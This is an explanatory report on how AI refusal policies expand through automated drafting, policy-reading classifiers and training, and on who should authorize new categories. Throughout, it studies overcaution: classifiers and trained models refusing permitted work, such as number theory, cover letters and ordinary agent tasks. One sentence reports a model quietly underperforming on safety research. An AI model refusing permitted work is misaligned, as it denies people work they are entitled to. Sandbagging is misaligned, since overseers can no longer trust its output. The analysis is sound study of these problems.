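# Who should authorize new refusal categories when an AI model's safety policy updates automatically

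## What is a refusal policy, and what counts as expanding it?

A refusal policy consists of the written rules, training and filters that determine which requests an AI model declines. Companies such as Anthropic and OpenAI have rules against their models helping with activities such as designing weapons or running scams. They revise these rules as the models gain abilities and people find new ways to misuse them. A prohibited category is a named class of requests or content that the policy forbids, such as help with fraud. An expansion is any change that makes the model refuse requests it used to answer.

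People used to draft every expansion. Software can now propose one or put it into effect without a person having drafted it, which is called automatic expansion. The authorizer is the person or body whose approval an expansion needs before, or soon after, it takes effect. The candidates are the software itself, company staff, a board, an outside body, a regulator, a legislature and the public. Choosing among them requires knowing what has changed, which is hard because a refusal policy is not one document.

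### The layers of a refusal policy

Most users who read any policy read the usage policy, which sets terms for people. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* covers anyone who submits inputs to the company's products. It has 15 sections of universal prohibitions, from weapons design to sexually explicit content. Users who break them risk a warning, limits on their use or the loss of their account.

The behaviour document describes how the model itself should act. OpenAI's is the Model Spec, which *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (OpenAI, 2026) calls the company's "formal framework for model behavior". An older version, reproduced in part in Naftiko's *OpenAI Model Spec*, says it is complemented by separate usage policies on how people should use the products. Anthropic's is a constitution. *Anthropic Publishes New Claude AI Constitution* (Azar, 2026) reports that the company uses it directly in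 training, to produce synthetic data (examples written by a model) and to rank candidate responses. The constitution includes a few hard constraints, such as a ban on helping with bioweapons.

Training examples form the next layer. A model learns what to decline from many examples rather than looking up a clause for each request, so the examples determine what it refuses in practice. Outsiders see little of this training. The legal scholar Yuval Shany welcomed the constitution's openness but complained that it gives little context on how Anthropic builds it into training. He also found its section on the company's more specific guidelines "very brief and abstract" in *Professor Yuval Shany discusses Claude's new constitution in latest article*.

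Finally, safeguard classifiers are separate models that check requests or answers against a policy and can block them. Oblakov, Sadiekh and Kokuykin (2026) describe a small one in *HiveTraceGuard-Pro* that returns a single verdict, safe or unsafe, and leaves blocking, refusing or rewriting to the surrounding application. They point out that a developer can update such a guard without retraining the assistant. Some guards use a fixed set of categories, while others take the policy as an input at run time, so editing that input can change what they flag without any training.

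### How one layer can change without the others

In October 2026, OpenAI reorganized its Model Spec around five values, including faithfulness to human intent and harm minimization (*An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*). A Chinese-language report from 凤凰网, *OpenAI更新《模型规范》* (2026), which relays Reuters, adds that OpenAI's current models did not yet fully reflect the new text and that the company was still exploring training methods to close the gap. On the day of its release, the new Spec was therefore a better guide to what OpenAI wanted from its models than to what they would refuse.

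Filters can also change while the written policy stays the same. Under its *Cyber Verification Program*, Anthropic gives vetted security professionals one of three tiers of access and adjusts its cyber safeguards to the tier, while the Usage Policy "still applies in full". Two customers under the same written rules can therefore get different answers to the same request. Anthropic warns members that they may still encounter both "model refusals and classifier blocks" on work the program allows. These need separate fixes, because retraining the model doesn't change the classifier.

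A filter may also block more than the written policy prohibits. Anthropic's *Real-time cyber safeguards on Claude Opus and Sonnet*, an earlier help page, described blocks on requests that might indicate "prohibited or high-risk" use, and the Usage Policy states that encountering a block "does not by itself indicate a violation". If a classifier starts to block something the written rules allow, the refusal policy has expanded, even though the rules haven't changed.

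Some of these blocks are deliberate caution. Others are false positives, permitted requests that the system refuses or flags by mistake, and their number can change without anyone deciding to change it. Oblakov and colleagues tested their guard on Russian requests, keeping its cut-off fixed. The guard flagged 1.6% of the harmless requests in their clean form and 26.2% when the text looked as if it had been typed in the wrong keyboard layout.

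### Four kinds of change

Expansions come in four kinds. Take a policy that forbids help with fraud:

- A new application leaves the category as it is and brings a fresh sort of case under it. A user asks for a text message that imitates a parcel courier and demands a small customs fee. The model used to write such messages and now declines, because someone has noticed that they are scams.
- A stricter threshold leaves the definition alone and lowers the amount of suspicion that triggers a refusal. A landlord asks for a firm reminder about overdue rent. The classifier rates the request 40% likely to be a scam, as it did last month, but last month the cut-off stood at 50% and today it stands at 30%.
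- A wider definition changes what the category means. The developer rewrites "fraud" to include misleading advertising, and a man selling a tired used car can no longer get a listing that calls it nearly new.
- A new category covers ground that the policy did not touch before. The developer adds a ban on gambling advice, and a football fan who asks which team to back on Saturday gets a refusal.

Real revisions can be hard to classify as either clarifications or expansions. In October 2026 Anthropic published a revised Usage Policy with a new section on deceptive campaigns. Anthropic's *2026 Usage Policy update* (2026) presents the section as a consolidation, stating that the policy "already prohibited this activity" but that the rules were spread across the parts on elections, fraud, privacy and disinformation. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic bans Claude-built fake sites aimed at gaming AI answers*,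 compared the old and new wording and reported a new ban on networks of sites built to steer the answers people get from search engines and AI tools. Both readings are defensible. The general rules against deception could already have covered such a network, but its owner could have disputed that, and the explicit clause leaves no room to do so. A company that can label its own change a clarification has some control over how much scrutiny the change receives.

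Rijo found that the same revision lowered the threshold for penalizing an account. Anthropic could previously act if it learned of a violation, and now it can act if it suspects one. The change doesn't apply to refusals, but lowering a threshold could expand a refusal policy in the same way. The revision also removed a ban on personalized vote targeting. That narrows the policy, which carries its own risks but is not an expansion.

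### Different lists, different values

Whether a category is new depends on the existing list, and these lists vary widely. *Safety Systems Watch What the Model Says, Not What the Child Says* (Egal and Taskin, 2026) audited 17 sets of safety categories from companies and researchers. Microsoft's Azure AI Content Safety has 4 categories, OpenAI's moderation model has 13, and Meta's Llama Guard has 14. Anthropic's Usage Policy had 14 at the time of the count, before the autumn revision took effect. The number of categories is a poor measure of strictness, since four broad categories can forbid as much as fourteen narrow ones.

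Egal and Taskin coded the definition of every Llama Guard category as a description of the model's output, and every section of Anthropic's policy as a description of the user's intent. The lists also differ in substance. Llama Guard has a category for responses that contain specialized financial, medical or legal advice, while Anthropic allows its customers to offer personal advice in those fields if a qualified person reviews it first and the recipient is told that AI was involved.

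Part of the disagreement comes from differing estimates of danger, which evidence can narrow, but part comes from differing values. Anthropic's policy forbids sexually explicit content, including erotic chats. Since November 2026 it has also forbidden sustained and needless cruelty toward the company's own models. EconoTimes' *Anthropic to Prohibit Sustained, Needless Abuse of AI Models Nov. 12* (2026) connects this rule with the company's inquiry into whether AI systems could have interests that deserve moral consideration. A specialist can measure how much a model helps with making a nerve agent, but has no comparable way to determine whether adults should be allowed to ask for erotica. Categories like these are value choices, and technical expertise gives nobody a special claim to make them.

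### Four terms from administrative law

Public agencies have faced a similar problem for a long time, since they too make rules that bind people who never voted on them. Administrative law, which governs how agencies use their powers, supplies four terms:

- Rulemaking is the making of a general rule for future cases, usually after the agency has published a draft and taken comments from the public.
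- Adjudication is the deciding of a single case, which may also create a principle for later ones.
- Delegation is the handing of a decision to another body, within limits set by whoever holds the power.
- Notice means telling affected people what a rule is, and in rulemaking what the agency proposes it to be, in time for them to act on it.

These duties were developed for governments. A private company that edits its own usage policy owes them to its users only if a statute or contract creates them, so the terms are used here as tests of good practice, not as statements of what the law requires of Anthropic or OpenAI.

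### The cryptanalysis ban of December 2026

Cryptanalysis is the search for ways to break cryptography, the mathematics that keeps messages, payments and passwords private. AI models became good at it during 2026, and for some months their makers treated the results as research worth publishing. In July, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described two attacks, neither of which affected systems in use: one that significantly weakened HAWK, a digital signature scheme designed to withstand quantum computers, and a new one on a reduced version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its type.

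In a joint statement on 5 December, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI said that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models. The flaws lay in the underlying mathematics and posed no immediate threat to the public. The companies had reported them to the US government and consulted it closely on what to disclose and when. They were withholding their methods and adding safeguards to their commercial and internal models so that the models would not help anyone develop new attacks. They also endorsed the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's argument that slowing legitimate research will not stop adversaries from making similar discoveries.

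Three days later, on 8 December, Anthropic turned the general promise into a rule. *Updates to our Usage Policy and cyber safeguards for cryptanalysis* prohibits using Claude to develop new or improved methods of breaking widely used cryptography, or to solve the mathematical problems on which its security rests. The rule took effect immediately, as CBS News' *Anthropic bars Claude from being used to crack encryption* also reported. Matching safeguards went live on Claude Opus 5.5, Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2. Anthropic expected them to affect less than 0.006% of sessions on Opus and gave no figure for the other two models. Users whose requests trigger the safeguards would soon see them under a new label, "cryptanalysis".

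The safeguards apply the same block to every customer, including verified members of the Cyber Verification Program. The program's highest tier is for teams that test power grids and interbank transfer systems, and Anthropic reviews applications for it together with the US government.

Anthropic does not intend to stop anyone from adding encryption to an app or finding bugs in cryptographic code. But it warned that the safeguards may block some work that breaks no rule, including the design of new cryptography and research in number theory and computational complexity theory, and that they may flag other permitted work by mistake. The announcement gives one way to report such errors, the `/feedback` command in Claude Code, the company's programming tool. Specialists are the most likely to hit the block, and it can still affect a large share of their working week, because the 0.006% of sessions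 figure averages them in with everyone who uses Opus for something else.

In the terms above, this was a new category, added to two layers at the same time, the usage policy and the classifiers. It could also be called a wider definition, since Anthropic files it under its existing cyber safeguards, but the older text fits it badly. The policy's section on computer systems forbids finding or exploiting vulnerabilities without the system owner's authorization, and a problem in number theory has no owner who could authorize the work.

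The ban resembles rulemaking in form because it sets a general rule for future cases, but Anthropic issued it without a draft, a comment period or advance notice of its terms. By contrast, Anthropic published the October revision on 8 October, five weeks before it took effect on 12 November. An obvious argument for moving faster in December is that the same notice would have given anyone looking for such attacks five weeks to use Claude in the search.

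The Information's *OpenAI Tells Researchers to Steer Clear of Cryptography-Breaking Math* reported that Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, had told the company's researchers to stop using its AI on mathematical problems that might break cryptography. This instruction restricts what staff may do, but does not by itself make a model refuse anything.

Anthropic announced the December ban in its own name. The announcement does not attribute the category to software, but it also does not identify the person or committee that approved it. What would change if software had proposed or activated the category, but the clause, the three models and the number theorist's blocked session were all the same?

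Suppose a monitoring program had detected a run of requests about factoring large numbers, drafted a "cryptanalysis" category and sent it to an employee, who approved it. The employee would still be accountable for the decision, but would have weighed reasons supplied by the program, and may have spent a minute reviewing a category that would have taken a week to write. If the program had activated the category without approval, the number theorist would have lost access before anyone at Anthropic knew it existed. Her error report would then reach staff who could not explain why the category covers parts of complexity theory, because none of them had defined it.

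A newly trained model might also begin to decline factoring problems as a side effect of training examples about hacking, without anyone having defined a refusal category. The number theorist would then have no label or announcement to consult, and she might reasonably conclude that the model was bad at mathematics.

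## How can software create or widen a prohibited category?

The monitoring program in the last example is invented, but real systems already do most of what it did. Language models help draft policy text, write rules from records of past failures, sort complaints into named harms and enforce new clauses without retraining. Training can also make a model refuse more requests even when nobody has written a rule. These methods differ in where a person has to approve the result, and some research systems don't require approval at any point.

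### Drafting a policy with a model's help

OpenAI's *Using GPT‑4 for content moderation* (2023) describes an early method for writing content policies, the rules on what a platform allows, in which people control the wording. Policy experts write a guideline, then choose and label a few examples. GPT-4 uses the guideline to label the same examples without seeing the experts' labels. Where the labels differ, the experts ask GPT-4 to explain its choices and clarify any ambiguous wording in the guideline. They repeat this until they are satisfied, and the finished policy becomes the basis for a classifier. OpenAI said the method cut the work from months to hours.

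Suppose a rule forbids "advice on weapons", and the experts have labelled a question about sharpening a kitchen knife as harmless. GPT-4 labels it a violation, because a knife can be a weapon. The experts might exempt household tools, or they might decide that the rule should cover knives and widen it. Either way, a person picks the new wording. The model still has some influence, because the experts reread the clauses where its labels differ from theirs. If the model and the experts mislabel an example in the same way, nobody has a reason to look at it again.

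OpenAI was also experimenting with ways to detect unknown risks. It aimed to give models a high-level description of harm and have them search for content that fits. The findings would then inform changes to existing policies, or new policies on risks not yet covered. Under this plan, software would find candidates for a new category, but OpenAI left open how much of the drafting people would do.

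The best-documented development since then is faster enforcement. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) describes Safety Reasoner, an internal model that reads a policy and reasons about whether content breaks it. OpenAI trained it by rewarding judgments that matched those of human experts, and uses it to update safety policies in production faster than it could retrain a classifier. OpenAI often releases new models with stricter policies, then adjusts them as it learns more about the risks.

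This practice is documented in deployment, so a launch can widen a prohibited category in a way that staff expect to revise. OpenAI doesn't say who approves the strict initial version or the later adjustments, and it describes no case in which Safety Reasoner drafted the category it enforces.

### Rules written from failures

Researchers have gone further and taken the experts out of the drafting. *ITERALIGN* (Chen, Wen and colleagues, 2024), an early example from when Llama 2 was a standard open model, used red-teaming prompts, which are requests designed to provoke bad answers. GPT-3.5 picked out the bad answers, and GPT-4 looked for what they had in common and wrote principles against it. The model in training then revised its answers to fit the principles and learned from the revisions, and the cycle repeated with the next batch of prompts.

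Many of the first principles were very broad. On Vicuna-7B, an open chat model, the first round produced an instruction not to "evaluate or support any harmful, unethical, or illegal actions". Read literally, this would stop a historian from getting an assessment of a bombing campaign. Later principles were narrower, such as an instruction from round 78 to double-check calculations. In a round on the larger Vicuna-13B, GPT-4's comment that a message was "neutral as it is an internal thought" ended up among the principles, even though it isn't a rule. A person reading the list would have noticed this, but the method doesn't include human review of the list.

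With the largest set of red-teaming prompts, Vicuna-7B's harmlessness score on a multiple-choice test rose from 0.79 to 0.93, and its helpfulness score barely changed. Llama-2-7B's harmlessness rose from 0.62 to 0.78, while its helpfulness fell from 0.68 to 0.64, a small drop of about two questions on a test with roughly 50 per category. Chen and colleagues did not test how often the trained models refuse harmless requests. This omission matters more than the drop, because a ban on supporting anything "unethical" would probably do the most damage by causing such refusals.

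A newer system has much better paperwork. Mao, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *SafeEvolve*, worked with agents, which are models that use tools such as email and booking sites. Their software edits two pieces of text that guide the agent: a general safety instruction and a library of short procedures called skills. It later trains the model to follow them. A language model studies the agent's recent failures and proposes a change to one of the two texts at a time. For the safety instruction, the template asks for:

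- the component to change
- the rationale
- the proposed text
- the expected effect on safety
- the expected cost to usefulness
- a note on how to reverse the edit

The template also requires edits to be "bounded and auditable" and warns against broad refusal. The software then runs the old and new versions on the same tasks. It keeps the edit if the average score rises by a set margin and if safety, performance on ordinary tasks and tool use have not worsened markedly. In the run that Mao and colleagues describe most fully, five proposals passed in ten rounds, and the library grew from 26 skills to 47.

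This form sets out the purpose of a change, its likely drawbacks and how to reverse it. That would help an official asked to approve a new rule, but in SafeEvolve no official receives the form. Automatic scoring rules determine whether an edit takes effect, so humans gave their approval earlier, when the researchers chose those rules and the test tasks.

The table gives results for two small open models. AgentHarm contains harmful requests along with harmless tasks, and AgentDojo contains ordinary tool-use tasks such as booking a hotel. AgentAlign is an earlier safety-training method that Mao and colleagues ran for comparison.

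| Model and method | Harmful requests refused (AgentHarm) | Score on harmless tasks (AgentHarm) | Ordinary tasks completed (AgentDojo) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B, unchanged | 29.0% | 83.1 | 59.8% |
| Qwen3.5-4B, SafeEvolve | 83.8% | 71.3 | 61.9% |
| Qwen3.5-4B, AgentAlign | 53.6% | 79.9 | 61.9% |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct, unchanged | 7.4% | 43.6 | 44.3% |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct, SafeEvolve | 71.9% | 63.4 | 60.8% |
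| Qwen3-4B-Instruct, AgentAlign | 87.5% | 15.8 | 18.6% |

SafeEvolve made both models refuse far more harmful requests. Its effect on permitted work was mixed. Qwen3.5-4B completed slightly more of the ordinary AgentDojo tasks, but its score on AgentHarm's harmless tasks fell by almost 12 points. That drop is hard to reconcile with Mao and colleagues' claim that the method strengthens safety "without sacrificing capability". The other model improved on both measures. The software had checked every edit against harmless tasks from its own test set, so Qwen3.5-4B's drop suggests that such a check guarantees little about requests outside that set.

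Some of this expansion needed no training. When Mao and colleagues gave an unmodified Qwen3.5-4B the new skills to read, it refused 77% of harmful requests, up from 29%, and its score on harmless tasks fell from 83.1 to 77.5.

SafeEvolve is a less clear case of creating categories. In a run that edited only the safety instruction, the first and last versions contain the same sentence about unsafe requests, and neither defines "unsafe". The edits mostly deal with missing details and with instructions that attackers plant in web pages or emails. The model must decide which requests are unsafe, so an increase in refusals here looks more like new applications of the existing category or a stricter threshold than a new category.

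Mao and colleagues also tried letting the edits to the skills continue while the model was in training. Qwen3.5-4B then refused 63% of harmful requests, compared with 84% when trained with a fixed set of evolved skills. The other model refused 6%, compared with 72%. Each accepted edit had to pass the same kind of test, so edits that look fine individually can evidently work badly together. Mao and colleagues recommend human oversight for high-impact changes, along with evaluators that the system cannot rewrite.

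### Categories built from user reports

Red-teaming finds only the failures that someone thought to provoke. Another source of categories is what people complain about. Rowe, Srivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Move Fast and Mend Things*, started with 5.7 million Reddit posts from January 2025 to June 2026 and used a language model to pick out 575,000 about harms from AI. They did not show the model any existing list of harms. It built one in three stages:

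1. It reduced each post to a few short concepts, such as "API token leaks".
2. It merged duplicate concepts in batches of 200, which left about 43,000.
3. It arranged the 20,000 most common into a hierarchy and wrote a definition for each entry, including where the entry stops and its neighbours begin.

The result has 12 categories and 47 subcategories. People wrote the prompts and checked samples at each stage. In one check, they found that about 30% of the posts the model had kept were not about harm from AI. The researchers accepted these false positives in order to miss very few relevant posts.

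Rowe and colleagues then compared their list with 24 risk areas in the MIT AI Risk Repository, a taxonomy compiled by experts. Their list fully covered 13 areas, partly covered 8 and missed 3, including the concentration of power and the welfare of AI systems. It covered cyberattacks but didn't mention weapons development. Reddit users had written about these subjects, but not often enough to produce a category. How often people discuss a risk is a poor guide to its severity, and a refusal policy built this way could miss bioweapons while devoting several clauses to software bugs. Rowe and colleagues also acknowledge that Reddit's users are younger, more male, more American and more educated than the public.

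The list picked up harms that the expert taxonomy lacked, such as unfair pay algorithms for delivery drivers and grief when a company discontinues an AI companion. A refusal would not help with either. One of the 12 categories includes wrongful account bans and excessive censorship by moderation systems, so anyone who turned the whole list into prohibitions would have to decide how to handle complaints about excessive restriction. Rowe and colleagues intend their list to inform developers and regulators. Someone would still have to choose which harms call for a refusal, and that is the natural point for a person to approve or reject a category.

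*Seeing the Unseen* (2026), which studies online advertising for illicit goods and services, comes closer to automating that choice. Its model receives a list of known illicit categories and may propose a new name when none of them fits. An open-ended version of the system found eight new categories, including usury, illegal immigration and software piracy. This is a research prototype, and a person could review each name before anything is blocked. The review would need more than technical skill, because labelling an advert with some of these categories means deciding whose law applies. The paper's illicit categories include surrogacy, which is legal in some countries and a crime in others, and the interest rate at which a loan becomes usury also depends on where the borrower lives.

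### Classifiers that read the policy

A new category has no effect until something enforces it. A traditional safeguard classifier is trained on thousands of examples that people have labelled safe or unsafe, without the policy behind the labels, so adding a category means collecting new examples and retraining. Newer classifiers take the policy text as an input, so they can apply a new category without either step.

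With gpt-oss-safeguard, the public version of OpenAI's tool, a developer supplies a policy and a message, and the model returns a judgment with its reasoning. OpenAI gives the example of a gaming forum that wants to find posts about cheating. The forum's staff could write a paragraph on cheating and start flagging posts without collecting labelled examples. The developer always decides which policy to use and what happens to the flagged content.

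*SingGuard* (2026), from a team at Ant Group, describes a similar classifier for text and images. It compares content with each active rule in turn and reports which rule the content broke. Content may pass as safe if no active rule covers the risk it poses, and a new rule should apply immediately. *Nemotron 3.5 Content Safety Moderator* (Singh, Doshi and colleagues, 2026) presents a small NVIDIA model that also accepts custom policies.

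These systems remove much of the work once needed to enforce a new category, though they don't write the category. Collecting examples and retraining a classifier takes time and usually involves several people, any of whom might ask whether the category is a good idea. With the newer design, the approver may be whoever has permission to edit a text file, and if a program has that permission, there may be no approver.

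A classifier can still misapply a policy after its text has been approved. When researchers changed the active rules, *SingGuard* followed them correctly 74% of the time, compared with 65% for a general model of similar design. OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) describes a harder test, in which a model judges each input under several policies and fails if any label is wrong. Safety Reasoner passed on 52.2% of inputs and the larger public model on 46.3%. Accuracy under any one policy must be at least this high and is probably much higher, but a company that runs many policies at once can expect frequent mistakes across them.

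Some of these mistakes are false positives. Singh and colleagues found that their model wrongly flagged 3% of harmless images across three collections. Most of these were forms, scanned pages and similar documents, which can resemble private data, although nobody at NVIDIA wrote a rule against helping people with forms.

Reading the classifier's explanations helps, but they are not fully reliable. OpenAI warns that its models' written reasoning can contain invented content, including language that doesn't reflect the policy they were asked to apply. A reviewer could therefore see a block explained by a clause that isn't in the policy.

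Policies in this form are also easy to share. OpenAI's *Helping developers build safer AI experiences for teens* (2026) released a set of safety policies for teenagers, written as prompts for gpt-oss-safeguard. A developer who adopts these policies has approved them for their own product, even if OpenAI wrote all of the text.

Other systems change enforcement by editing a collection of cases. *Case as Judge* (2026) describes a prototype that compares each post with labelled precedents, so adding or relabelling cases can widen a category without changing the model or its instructions. *VLM as Policy* (2025) describes a related system used at Kuaishou, a Chinese short-video platform. The system refines its policy from online feedback and can update daily by adding new violations and retraining. A person could approve each case before it joins the collection, but would need to work quickly to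 keep up with daily updates.

### Refusals that nobody wrote

Every method so far leaves a readable record, such as a clause, a skill or a labelled case. Training can widen refusals without leaving one. A model uses the same parameters for all requests, so training it to refuse some also changes how it handles others that look similar. If the examples teach it to refuse questions about killing people, it may also refuse to help a programmer kill a process on a Linux server.

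The AgentAlign results in the table may show this on a large scale. After AgentAlign training, Qwen3-4B-Instruct refused 87.5% of harmful requests, up from 7.4%. Its score on harmless AgentHarm tasks fell from 43.6 to 15.8, and the share of ordinary AgentDojo tasks it completed fell from 44.3% to 18.6%, though no rule prohibited ordinary tasks such as booking hotels. These scores measure whether the agent finished the job, so part of the drop may be lost skill rather than refusal, and a customer would find it hard to tell the difference. The same method did little harm to Qwen3.5-4B, so a developer can't assume that training that was safe for one model will be safe for the next.

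Software can now run this kind of training with very little supervision. The system in *ReSI* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) attacks a model, collects the successful attacks, tries different ways of training against them and adopts the best new version as the target for the next round. It writes no policy text. Across four models, the average success rate of one difficult attack left out of the training fell from 86.0% to 31.5%.

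ReSI guards against excessive refusal. It can use a training method that gives no reward for refusing a harmless request, and before adopting a new version, it checks that the model still follows instructions and doesn't refuse too much. The limits are set relative to the original model rather than the previous round, so small losses can't add up beyond the limits. Among the versions that pass, however, the system always picks the one with the largest gain in safety. It will accept extra refusals up to the limit for a slightly safer model, so whoever sets the limit decides how much the model may refuse. Zheng and colleagues report that compliance with harmless requests largely survived, though results varied between models.

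If there is no clause to approve, a person could still approve the training examples, the limits or the finished model's test results. Outsiders can catch some changes by asking a model the same questions every month, but a change in behaviour doesn't always look like a refusal. In November 2026, OpenAI reported that one of its models had done worse work on some safety research without saying so.

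### From a cluster of requests to a live category

A company whose policy forbids help with fraud could combine several of these methods. In a hypothetical example, its monitoring program flags 3,000 requests in one week for what look like forged reference letters. In a typical request, a user asks for a favorable reference from a former landlord who, judging by the rest of the chat, doesn't exist. The program groups the requests, and a language model names the group "fabricated references" and defines the category as "requests to write a reference in another person's voice". The model then fills in a form like SafeEvolve's, listing the expected downside as small and deletion of the clause as the way to reverse the change.

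The definition is too wide. Managers often ask employees to draft their own references, and assistants write letters for their bosses to sign. A person who read the definition alongside 20 of the flagged requests might have limited it to references from people who don't exist or haven't agreed to give one.

Next, the program tests the clause. It catches 90% of the forged requests and blocks almost nothing in a random sample of ordinary traffic, so it passes. But reference letters are rare, and the random sample contains hardly any. Suppose users asked for 50,000 of them that week, of which 47,000 were legitimate, and the clause blocks one in ten of the legitimate ones:

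- Forged requests blocked: 90% of 3,000 = 2,700
- Legitimate requests blocked: 10% of 47,000 = 4,700

Nearly two-thirds of the blocked requests are legitimate, but if the service handles 100 million requests a week, the wrongly blocked ones make up about 0.005% of the total. An employee who sees only that figure and a one-line summary will probably click "approve", but asking for a test on ordinary reference letters would reveal the problem within the hour.

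The program adds the clause to the classifier's policy, and the category takes effect. If the company requires an employee's approval at this point, the software has proposed the expansion and a person has authorized it. Otherwise, the software has both proposed and authorized the expansion.

Some months later, the company trains its next model, using the blocked conversations among its examples of what to decline. The new model refuses to write forged references, but it also hesitates over cover letters, because many of the blocked conversations came from people applying for jobs. When complaints arrive, an employee follows the instructions on the form and deletes the clause. The classifier stops blocking references that afternoon, but the model still hesitates over cover letters.

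## Why do prohibited categories tend to widen?

The clause on fabricated references was too wide from the day the program wrote it, but other categories start with sensible limits and widen later. Scope creep is the usual term for a prohibition gradually spreading beyond its approved purpose. It has at least three causes. Reviewers may judge borderline cases more harshly once clear ones become rare, companies and governments may find a broad ban cheaper or safer than a precise one, and a blocking system built for one purpose can be reused for another. Psychologists have tested the first cause in experiments, while the case for the other two rests on legal argument and a few well-documented histories.

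### Judging borderline cases when clear ones are rare

*Prevalence-induced concept change in human judgment* (Levari, Gilbert and colleagues, 2018) reports seven experiments on whether people widen a category when its members become scarce. In the first, 21 Harvard students saw 1,000 dots, one at a time, ranging from very purple to very blue, and judged whether each was blue. Half of the first 200 dots came from the blue end of the range. For one group, this share then fell in steps to 6%, and by the end the group was calling dots blue that it had earlier called not blue. The other group, whose share stayed at 50%, barely changed its answers.

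In the last experiment, which comes closest to a safety reviewer's job, 84 students acted as members of a research ethics board and approved or rejected 240 short proposals that other people had already rated from ethical to unethical. One ambiguous proposal was to give people a plant, tell them it relieves itching, and record their reactions when it causes itching instead. For half the students, the share of clearly unethical proposals they saw fell from a third to about 4%. These students became more likely to reject ambiguous proposals.

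Levari and colleagues also varied the dot experiment to see what would stop the widening:

- They told students in advance that blue dots would become rarer. The category still widened.
- They asked some students to answer consistently, and offered some of those a chance at a $10 bonus for doing so. The category widened in both groups, though the shift appears to have been smaller where money was on offer.
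- They cut the share of blue dots abruptly instead of gradually, which made no clear difference.
- They made blue dots more common, and the category narrowed.

These are small samples of students at one university, and each dot stayed on the screen for half a second, whereas a company's policy staff have written definitions and more time. A more serious limit is that nobody told the students whether their answers were right. In *Feedback moderates the effect of prevalence on perceptual decisions*, Lyu, Levari and colleagues (2021) repeated the dot task online with and without feedback after each answer, and analysed results from 51 people. When blue dots became rare, the same people called more of the borderline dots blue without feedback, as before, but fewer with it.

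Lyu and colleagues suggest that people who see only their own answers notice that they keep pressing "no" and may compensate with a few more yeses. The researchers also suggest that showing people their mistakes makes them more cautious about pressing "yes", because they notice that most of those mistakes are now false alarms.

A safety team is likely to hear more about the dangerous requests it misses than about the harmless ones it blocks. A victim or a journalist may report the result of a missed request, but a user whose harmless request is blocked may just reword it or try another company's model. Regular reports of overturned blocks would help correct this, but someone would still have to decide which blocks were wrong, and it is harder to judge whether a request is unethical than whether something is blue.

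### Do language models do the same?

Nobody appears to have run the dot experiment, or anything close to it, on a language model. The nearest machine test is Albrecht and Spektor's *Prevalence-Induced Concept Change*, which trained a very small neural network with a short memory to sort numbers into high and low. High numbers became rare partway through the training. On a test where they were also rare, the network favored the common category, recognizing only 61% of the high numbers and almost never calling a low number high. The students did the opposite. One would expect the network's bias from a system trained to minimize errors, but a network this small is weak evidence about models that read policies.

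Language models judge the same item differently depending on what surrounds it. In *Judged in Company* (Xie and Alanwar, 2026), five small models rated 2,000 social media comments for harm in batches of 25. Shuffling the comments into new batches changed 13–16% of the decisions, while trivial changes such as rewording the instructions changed at most 7%. One model flagged 49% of the comments when it saw them one at a time and 31% when it saw them in batches. *AMEL* (Temkit, 2026) found that a model's earlier verdicts in a conversation also shift its later ones, most strongly on items the model was initially unsure about.

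Neither experiment tested what happens as violations become rare. *Evaluating the Sensitivity of LLMs to Harmful Contents in Long Input* (2025) varied how much of a text was harmful. The models did best when about a quarter of the sentences were harmful and worse when very few were, partly because they overlooked the harmful ones. So there is no good evidence that language models widen categories as the students did, and there is some reason to expect them to miss rare violations instead.

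Software could still produce the students' result in a simpler way. Suppose a monitoring program has to send staff the 100 most suspicious requests each week. In a bad week, 80 of them are scams. After a successful crackdown only 3 are, but the program still sends 100, so the number of harmless requests staff see rises from 20 to 97. If the staff label some of these as violations and the next classifier learns from the labels, the category widens without any change in the model's judgment.

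### The arithmetic of rare violations

Even a very accurate classifier will be wrong about most of the people it flags if real violations are rare enough. Anthropic expected its cryptanalysis safeguards to affect less than 0.006% of sessions on Claude Opus, or 6 in 100,000. Suppose a classifier flags exactly that many, and assume that 1 session in 100,000 is a true violation:

- Flagged sessions: 6
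- True violations among them: at most 1
- False positives: at least 5 of the 6, or 83%

If the classifier caught the one real violation, it wrongly flagged 5 of 99,999 harmless sessions, an error rate of 0.005%. If it missed that violation, all six flags are false. The result depends heavily on the assumed number of real violations. If 5 sessions in 100,000 were true violations, as few as one flag in six could be false. Outsiders cannot tell these cases apart when a company reports only how many sessions it flags.

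Suppose the ban works and true violations fall by half. Over 200,000 sessions, the classifier used to raise 12 flags, of which 2 were correct (assuming it catches every violation). It now raises 11, of which 1 is correct, so the number of flags has fallen by only about 8%. A manager who watches only that number would conclude that the ban had hardly worked, and might ask for a lower threshold or a wider definition.

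If the company also trains its next model on every flagged session, as in the forged-references example, at least five in six of those sessions teach that model to refuse something permitted.

### Why a broad ban can be the easy choice

The legal scholar Eugene Volokh has tried to explain how one decision leads to another. In *The Mechanisms of the Slippery Slope* (Volokh, 2003), he looks for the specific ways in which adopting a first measure makes a second one more likely, including for people who wanted only the first. Several apply to refusal policies:

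- The first measure can make the second cheaper. A company that has built a classifier to catch malware can add phishing for the price of a paragraph.
- People may take the existence of a rule as evidence that the reasons behind it are sound, as Volokh argues in *Attitude-Altering Slippery Slopes*. A new employee who finds a ban on advice about opioid doses might assume that dosing advice is dangerous in general, and approve an extension to vitamins.
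- A rule that people easily evade can create demand for a stricter one. If scammers get their messages by calling them parodies, the company may stop writing parodies of banks.
- A carefully qualified rule can be too expensive to apply, or too easy to apply wrongly, so that a cruder one replaces it.

The last mechanism can also narrow a prohibition. In *Administration Cost Slippery Slopes*, Volokh gives the example of the US Supreme Court, which came within one vote of ending the obscenity exception to free speech, partly because the test for obscenity was so hard to administer.

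According to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), the company deliberately released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 with almost all biology queries blocked and sent to the less capable Opus 5 instead. It knew this would frustrate legitimate users, but waiting for a more precise classifier would have delayed the release by weeks or months, and misuse in biology could be catastrophic. The wish to release the model sooner was therefore a reason for a very broad safety restriction, although people usually think of commercial pressure as working against such restrictions.

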